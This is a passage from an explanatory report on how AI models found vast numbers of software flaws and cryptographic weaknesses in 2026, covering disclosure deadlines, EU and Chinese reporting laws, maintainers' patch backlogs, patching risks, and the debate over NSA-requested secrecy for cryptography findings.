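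Volunteers have the most reason to worry. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. It also wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average doesn't show that 30 days is usually enough, because maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then and the average leaves out the slowest repairs. According to Stenberg, assessing a report can take days, while the fix is usually quick.

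To make up for the shorter deadline, Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. The suggested patch may help less than it seems if most of the work is deciding whether the flaw is real.

Some maintainers think keeping flaws secret no longer helps much. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws, so embargoes matter much less than they did. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a related argument from Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build an exploit from public clues while an embargo is still in place. Both arguments are good reasons to patch faster but weaker reasons to publish an unfixed flaw, because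 attackers also have to sort through many false alarms, and a confirmed report would spare them that work.

A 30-day deadline is fair for a large company with a security team, which can plan for it. A project run by two volunteers is more likely to miss it, so its users depend on Anthropic granting extensions generously.

### What the law requires in Europe and China

These policies are voluntary, but some companies also have legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It sends these to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform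 affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If Anthropic told a European company on 4 January that attackers were using a flaw in its product, the company would have to warn the authorities by 5 January, and Anthropic would aim to publish the flaw on 11 January. But if Claude found the flaw and there was no sign of an attack, the reporting duty wouldn't apply, however dangerous the flaw was. The duty therefore covers few of the flaws that AI companies report.

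While the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government database of unpatched flaws would tempt spies and thieves. Limiting the reporting duty to exploited flaws makes the database less tempting, because it holds fewer flaws and at least one attacker already knows about each of them. The law also lets the receiving authority delay passing on a report for security reasons.

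China's rules go much further. Since September 2021, companies that supply networked products in China have had to report any flaw in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, even if nobody is exploiting it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker, which seems to rule out asking a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.

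In late 2021 the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after an engineer there found Log4Shell and the company didn't promptly tell the ministry. The engineer had reported the flaw to the American foundation responsible for the software, as coordinated disclosure normally requires.

Early reports of flaws could help Chinese officials protect hospitals and power grids, but intelligence agencies could also exploit the flaws before anyone has patched them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove that the attackers learned of the flaws from the ministry.

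The rule also affects flaws that American models find. If Anthropic reports a critical flaw to a Chinese software company on 4 January 2027, the company must tell the ministry by 6 January. If no patch appears, everyone else learns about it on 3 February, four weeks after the ministry's deadline.

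## Can flaws be fixed as fast as they are found?

Short disclosure deadlines work only if someone can write a patch in time. Companies searching their own code are fixing thousands of flaws, but open-source projects are falling behind. From late May to early November 2026, Anthropic sent these projects between six and seven new reports for every flaw they patched.

### What Glasswing found

The partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, Reuters reported. Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. About a quarter of all these flaws, more than 33,000, have so far received a high or critical rating, though some of the others may not have a rating yet.

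The count of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey that covered only some of the partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean more than 600,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This extrapolation is risky because partners that found many flaws may have been more willing to answer, and Anthropic has an interest in a large total.

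In Anthropic's open-source scans, "verified" means that an outside security firm has confirmed the flaw is real, though it may not be new or important. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that verified flaws include some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainer won't fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

The partners' counts are hard to compare because each presumably applied its own standard. In May, Anthropic reported that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs across its most important systems, 400 of them serious, while Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities were all in one browser. If a programmer copied a mistake into 50 places, one company may count one flaw and another 50. A flaw on Cloudflare's own servers also disappears once Cloudflare fixes it, whereas Mozilla has to get its fix onto other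 people's computers.

There doesn't appear to be a public figure for how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed. The total shows that models can find flaws in very large numbers, but without a count of fixes it is hard to tell how much safer anyone is.

### From discovery to repair

The open-source scans have a much better public record. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November:

| Step | Flaws | What the number covers |
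|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 37,966 | Includes duplicates and false alarms |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 17% of those found |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 without it |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Nobody publishes a count |

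The longest queue is at the first stage, where nobody had reviewed or reported roughly 28,000 of the candidates. That queue is growing. Between late August and early November, models added 11,813 candidates, while the outside firms reviewed 1,368.

Confirmed flaws are also not always reported right away. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers were of flaws confirmed this way. Others had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says that many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. In May, 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting to be reported, more than the 530 that Anthropic had reported by then. Part of the delay comes from the maintainers' side, because Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

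The last measurable queue is reported flaws that have not been patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, which left 1,499. By 2 November, 4,458 were unpatched, almost three times as many. Between those dates, maintainers patched about 97 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

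This probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Many of the reports are recent, and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing a security fix. Maintainers also fix serious flaws first. By late May they had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them and about 2% of the others. The backlog of 4,000 would be much less alarming if most of the flaws were minor, but Anthropic's November totals don't show how many of them are serious.

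Mythos Preview's own ratings are a poor guide to how serious a flaw is. Of 1,752 flaws it rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as serious. In April, by contrast, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of a much smaller sample.

As with Copy Fail, a patch protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic's 629 patches may have reached most users or very few.

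### Why critics count only 217 fixes

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who has followed Anthropic's disclosures since April, called the results "a staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared the 37,966 findings with 217 fixes. The 217 is the number of entries labeled "fixed" in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same day. The dashboard total is the better measure of repairs, though Anthropic could avoid the confusion by explaining why the two numbers differ.

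Garrity also noted that the ledger listed about 1,650 duplicates in November, up from two in September. Anthropic uses this label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the rise shows that it had been counting some flaws twice. Garrity took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, but it is not evidence of that.

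He has better grounds for questioning the share of reviewed findings that were confirmed, which rose from 91.4% in late August to 94.2% in November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576 by 26 August. By November the confirmed total had grown by 1,433, but the reviewed total had grown by only 1,368. New reviews alone can't explain this, so Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or its way of counting.

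Garrity could trace 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or patches may have arrived first, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out any attacks that nobody noticed.

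### The burden on maintainers

AI first caused trouble for maintainers by producing false vulnerability reports. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg of curl complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. People could ask a chatbot for a flaw and submit its answer in the hope of a reward, while curl's small team had to check every claim. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for such reports.

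Ending a bug bounty discourages people who submit junk reports for money, but honest researchers lose their pay too. Bounties reward finding flaws, which made sense when finding them was harder than fixing them. A project with a fixed budget might now do better to pay for fixes.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers have since gone from receiving mostly "slop" to receiving high-quality reports. However, a plausible report may take days to assess, while a maintainer can reject an obviously bad one in minutes.

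OSS Scanner, the free service Anthropic launched in October, sends the model's reports directly to projects that sign up, without waiting for human review. Some of those reports will be wrong. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service accepts established projects that matter to the security of many users, and normally excludes new ones. Anthropic built it for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports, so it offers little to those that are furthest behind.

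Curl's results suggest how much of maintainers' time unreviewed reports can take. Of 34 published reports from the scanner, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet assessed nine. If each of the 25 assessed reports took three hours, the maintainers spent 75 hours to learn of six minor flaws. Some rejected reports may still have described ordinary bugs worth fixing, and a less carefully audited project would probably benefit more from the service. But curl's maintainers confirmed only 24% of the reports they assessed, while outside firms confirm 94%. The gap exists partly because a maintainer applies a stricter standard than a firm that counts any real bug.

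Unreviewed reports can also repeat each other. By 8 October, maintainers who had asked for findings in bulk had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to EconoTimes. On 2 November, Anthropic put the number of reports sent without outside review at 3,225, after it stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. If the two figures cover the same reports, about a third of what these maintainers received were duplicates or findings Anthropic later withdrew. Anthropic could spare them much of this work by checking its findings for duplicates before sending them.

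### Can the catalogues keep up?

Users install a patch sooner if they know it fixes a security flaw. Most organisations learn this from the flaw's CVE number and from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. The NVD's analysts add details such as a severity score and the affected versions. Scanning software uses these details to identify which machines need the patch, for example in a hospital.

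Both systems were under strain before Mythos Preview. NIST sharply cut back its analysis in February 2024, leaving thousands of flaws without these details. In April 2025 the contract for running the CVE programme nearly expired before CISA extended it. The news site Forkast reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and cited projections of more than 60,000 for 2026. VulnCheck found that the actual number had reached 93,450 by 9 November, a rate that would bring the year's total to about 109,000.

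Only about 0.5% of these, 442 by Garrity's count, came directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's partners and other users of AI may account for many more, but a CVE number doesn't show whether a model found the flaw.

Many of Anthropic's findings never reach the catalogue. The findings had led to 230 CVE records and 503 security advisories on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and some flaws have both. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some ship a fix without one. Skipping the advisory saves them work, but a company that installs security patches before ordinary updates may then leave the flaw open for months.

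### Adding repair capacity

Companies that search their own code have patched flaws the fastest. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers have patched about 23 a week of the vulnerabilities Anthropic found. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership, since a company can fix its own code without reporting the flaw privately, waiting for a volunteer to have time, or agreeing on a publication date.

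Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" could be anything from a serious flaw to a careless setting, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 629 open-source patches. But it suggests that a company with enough engineers and unlimited access to a strong model can fix many problems.

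#### Patches written by AI

The patches that Anthropic suggests in its reports save a maintainer some programming, but someone still has to check that each patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks. It also cites a finding that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced such risks. That figure covers code generation in general, and a small fix with a good test should be safer than a new program.

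A hasty patch can also show attackers where to look. *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Terra Security, another company with products to sell, has seen a sharp rise in vulnerabilities in code that developers had supposedly fixed. If a patch closes one route to a flaw but leaves a similar one open, anyone who reads the patch can search for the second route. So a maintainer who accepts an AI's patch under pressure may save time at first but have to repair the same code again later.

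#### Money and tools for maintainers

AI companies mostly offer maintainers free use of their models. Anthropic says eligible open-source contributors can get six months of its Claude Ultra plan. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers sort and process bug reports. This help is closer to what maintainers need, because they spend much of their time sorting reports. Neither programme has published how many more flaws maintainers fixed as a result.

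Paying people to fix the flaws might be surprisingly cheap. If assessing and fixing each one takes two working days at $800 a day, clearing all 4,458 unpatched reports would cost about $7 million, a fifth of the fund that Anthropic announced in August for securing open-source software. Finding the people is harder. Only a few programmers may know a particular library well enough to change it safely, and a project can't let a stranger rewrite its encryption code just because they are being paid to do it.

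#### Power grids, railways and hospitals

The Anthropic Cyber Mission combines OSS Scanner with Anthropic's on-site programme for infrastructure defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic has brought in 11 firms for the infrastructure programme. On-site help suits equipment that operators can't easily switch off for an update. When it announced the mission, Anthropic admitted that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

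Google's security subsidiary Wiz has made a similar offer. It used AI to look for flaws in railways, hospitals and other infrastructure, and in September invited all infrastructure operators to apply for free scans (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*). A scan is useful to a railway that has never had one, provided the railway has staff to fix the flaws it finds.

### Choosing what to patch first

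Organisations can't install patches for 93,450 flaws at once, so they have to choose which to fix first. The main American tool for choosing is CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. In November 2021, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to repair the flaws in the catalogue by set dates, normally within two weeks for newer ones. The order didn't bind private companies, though they can use the same list.

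The catalogue makes the work manageable because attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. An organisation following it would have had to rush to fix only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has used it in an attack. As AI shortens the time between a patch and a working exploit, more victims may be hit before a flaw is listed.

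The US government's newer Gold Eagle programme uses AI to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to patch or work around first. That would be valuable if the programme can identify dangerous flaws before attackers use them.

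Some protections don't depend on patches. Anthropic advises organisations to choose safer default settings, require a second login step and keep detailed logs. These measures also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, so they are worthwhile for a hospital that can't patch much faster.

### When patching causes the outage

Installing patches faster has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

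The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is only one of the five cases, so together they aren't evidence that faster patching is bringing down American computer systems. But rushed patches could plausibly cause outages. Jeremie Harris, the head of Gladstone AI, also warned later that month that rapid fixes can cause disruptions, EconoTimes reported.

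The risk of an outage grows with the number of patches, even if each one is as safe as before. If each untested update has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 20 a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month, and a company that installs 100 has about a 39% chance. A fivefold increase is realistic for some products, since one release from Palo Alto Networks in the spring contained over five times as many patches as usual.

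Testing every update for weeks would bring back the delay that attackers exploit. A better compromise is to install an update on a few machines first, watch them for a few hours and keep a quick way to undo the change. This works well for a company with thousands of similar office computers. A hospital with only one computer to run its scanner has no spare on which to try the update, and may reasonably disconnect that computer from the internet until someone has tested the update.

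## Should some findings be kept secret?

Some of the weaknesses that AI found in 2026 are in the mathematics of cryptography, not in a program's code, so no maintainer can patch them. Cryptography keeps data secret and proves who sent it. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, calls, Wi-Fi, cars and power grids among the things it protects. In December the US government and two AI companies confirmed that such weaknesses exist, but did not say which methods they affect.

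### Why a weak method is worse than a bug

Mozilla can fix a bug in Firefox itself, but when an encryption method is weak, every browser, bank and phone that relies on it has to switch to a different one. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one. The NSA (2026) warned that some devices may be impossible to update, because the cryptography that checks their software is built into the hardware. Their owners would have to buy new devices.

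Spies also record encrypted traffic now in the hope of reading it later. In the cryptographer Michele Mosca's formula, data is at risk if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to switch encryption methods, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old method. If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and switching takes five, the old method has to hold for 25 years, because switching doesn't protect traffic that spies have already recorded.

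Digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender, are less exposed to this problem. A forged signature only works while users still accept signatures of that type, so users are safe if they stop accepting the old ones before attackers can forge them.

### What the companies published

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST was considering HAWK as a future standard, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

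The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so breaking a method with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps, roughly 18 billion billion times as many as breaking one with 64 bits. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users in danger. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

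Anthropic also published a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES normally scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and the attack works on only seven, so it doesn't threaten AES as people use it.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in an old form of RSA, which uses 1024-bit keys. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number, about 309 digits long in a 1024-bit key. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents, guided by human experts, found both weaknesses within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, where an attacker who can share work among many keys does less work for each. American standards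 have ruled out 1024-bit keys for new government signatures since 2014, and longer keys are easy to get, so owners of old equipment had an alternative.

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points behind several of the new quantum-resistant methods. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explained that the new attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer to threaten systems in use. The attack does not improve on known attacks that use ordinary computers.

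In all these cases publication was fairly safe, because the method was unused or obsolete or the attack was impractical.

### What the companies kept back

Other findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the AI companies had been in talks with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

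On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the move the same day. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and doesn't mention the discoveries.

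The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

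The companies did not announce a pause and defended their testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But a Reuters report the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

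The sources also said the NSA was considering stricter rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

The evidence for a pause comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). OpenAI's Sam Altman did not publicly confirm a pause, but said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees it. Several news organisations reported a pause, so at least some research probably stopped. It is much harder to tell how free the companies were to refuse. VandeHei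 also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly.

### The case for secrecy

If the weakness is in a method that half the internet uses, a 30-day disclosure deadline would expire years before most users could replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI know more about the findings than almost anyone, yet they don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, even after bringing the date forward by several years. A hospital with old equipment will take longer. If the companies published a practical attack now, foreign intelligence agencies could use it throughout that time, including on traffic they have already recorded.

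Even a hint can help an attacker, as the quick discovery of Copy Fail suggests. Naming a weak method would let rivals direct their models at it.

American officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work. This is a good reason to keep the team small, especially after outsiders used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview.

Secrecy about cryptography has worked before. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the company's designers had known in 1974 about a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher DES against it and, after consulting the NSA, kept the technique secret. Academic researchers did not publish it until around 1990.

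### Will others find the same thing?

DES is a weak guide to how long a secret can last now. Suppose switching takes three years and the chance of rediscovery is constant. If outsiders need 16 years on average to find the weakness, there is a 17% chance they will find it before the switch is complete. If they need one year, the chance is 95%. The recent findings seem closer to the second case, because Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within months, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones.

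Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has erased most of the American lead in this area.

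This is a much better argument against pausing research than against keeping a finding secret. A company that finds a weakness and tells only the government can still help defenders prepare. If the company stops looking, a foreign agency may find the weakness first, and American defenders won't know they need to hurry.

### Can experts check a secret?

Outside experts could easily check the HAWK result. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, experts still have to check that the theorem describes the real cipher.

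A company can prove that it has a practical attack without revealing how it works, for example by forging a signature for a key that somebody else chose. It can't do this for an attack that is faster than expected but still too slow to run, and outsiders can judge such an attack only by reading the mathematics. Such weaknesses cause no immediate danger, so they would fit the government's description.

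Without details, people have been guessing, and Soghoian (2026) collected several of the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods used to secure websites, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, the cryptography engineer who doubts the value of embargoes, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that ordinary computers might be able to attack the common 256-bit elliptic curves more efficiently than previously thought. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was "broken".

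Cryptographers may call an encryption method broken when someone finds any attack faster than its designers intended. An attack that reduced the work from 2^128 steps to 2^100 would be 268 million times faster but still require far more work than any computer could do. A bank manager who reads "broken" is likely to think thieves can already read the bank's traffic.

The secrecy protected less than intended, because the official guidance gave attackers clues about where to look while defenders still couldn't tell how urgent the problem was. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that websites widely use some of the methods the NSA wants removed. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply after the announcement. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued only a short statement on 3 December that named no affected methods. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed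 migrations, which are expensive and can cause outages. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

### Can a spy agency decide fairly?

The NSA protects American systems and also spies on foreign ones, so a weakness that endangers an American bank may help the agency read a foreign government's messages. If the agency alone saw new findings first, it could use a weakness before anyone else could defend against it. The AI companies said the weaknesses had "always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

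The NSA's record gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. The agency helped keep differential cryptanalysis secret while IBM strengthened DES against the technique. But in 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in NIST's standards, and NIST moved to drop it the following year. In December 2026 the NSA urged people to stop using vulnerable methods, which it had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to keep exploiting them. That advice was mostly for American classified and military systems, though, and Soghoian notes that many cryptographers distrust the agency.

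The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new, non-public flaw submits it to a board. Its members come from intelligence and law enforcement agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce, Energy and the Treasury. They consider how many people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying and police work, as well as the effects on American companies and allies. If they can't agree, they vote. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

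The NSA has a large role in this too. It runs the board's secretariat, and agencies must report flaws in NSA-approved cryptography to the NSA, which then submits them. Outsiders can't easily check the results. For 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but did not say how many it had kept secret.

The process binds only government agencies. Anthropic could publish a weakness even if the board preferred secrecy, unless another law or a contract prevented it. Once a company tells the NSA about an unpublished weakness, the agency arguably has to submit it for review, but neither the NSA's announcement nor the companies' joint statement mentions the process. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the government can in effect decide what the public learns, even though the companies are formally free to choose.

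Security clearances would reduce that freedom. Officials could classify a finding before its discoverers published it, and the board might then be the only place to argue for disclosure. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could even lose access to their own work.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that they may need time to assess a dangerous finding before publishing it. But she opposes slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she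 has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

Her approach still leaves the risk of theft, because continued research produces more secrets to steal. But pausing research would also harm security, because the world is moving to newer cryptographic methods that need testing. If Mythos Preview had found the attack on HAWK five years later, HAWK might already have been protecting software updates. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, provided that some of the new methods survive.

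A pause that covered only methods already in wide use would let researchers keep testing the methods meant to replace them. Anthropic published its lattice papers in November, while its cryptography research was reportedly on hold, so the NSA's request may have allowed such work. But the papers may have been finished before the pause began.
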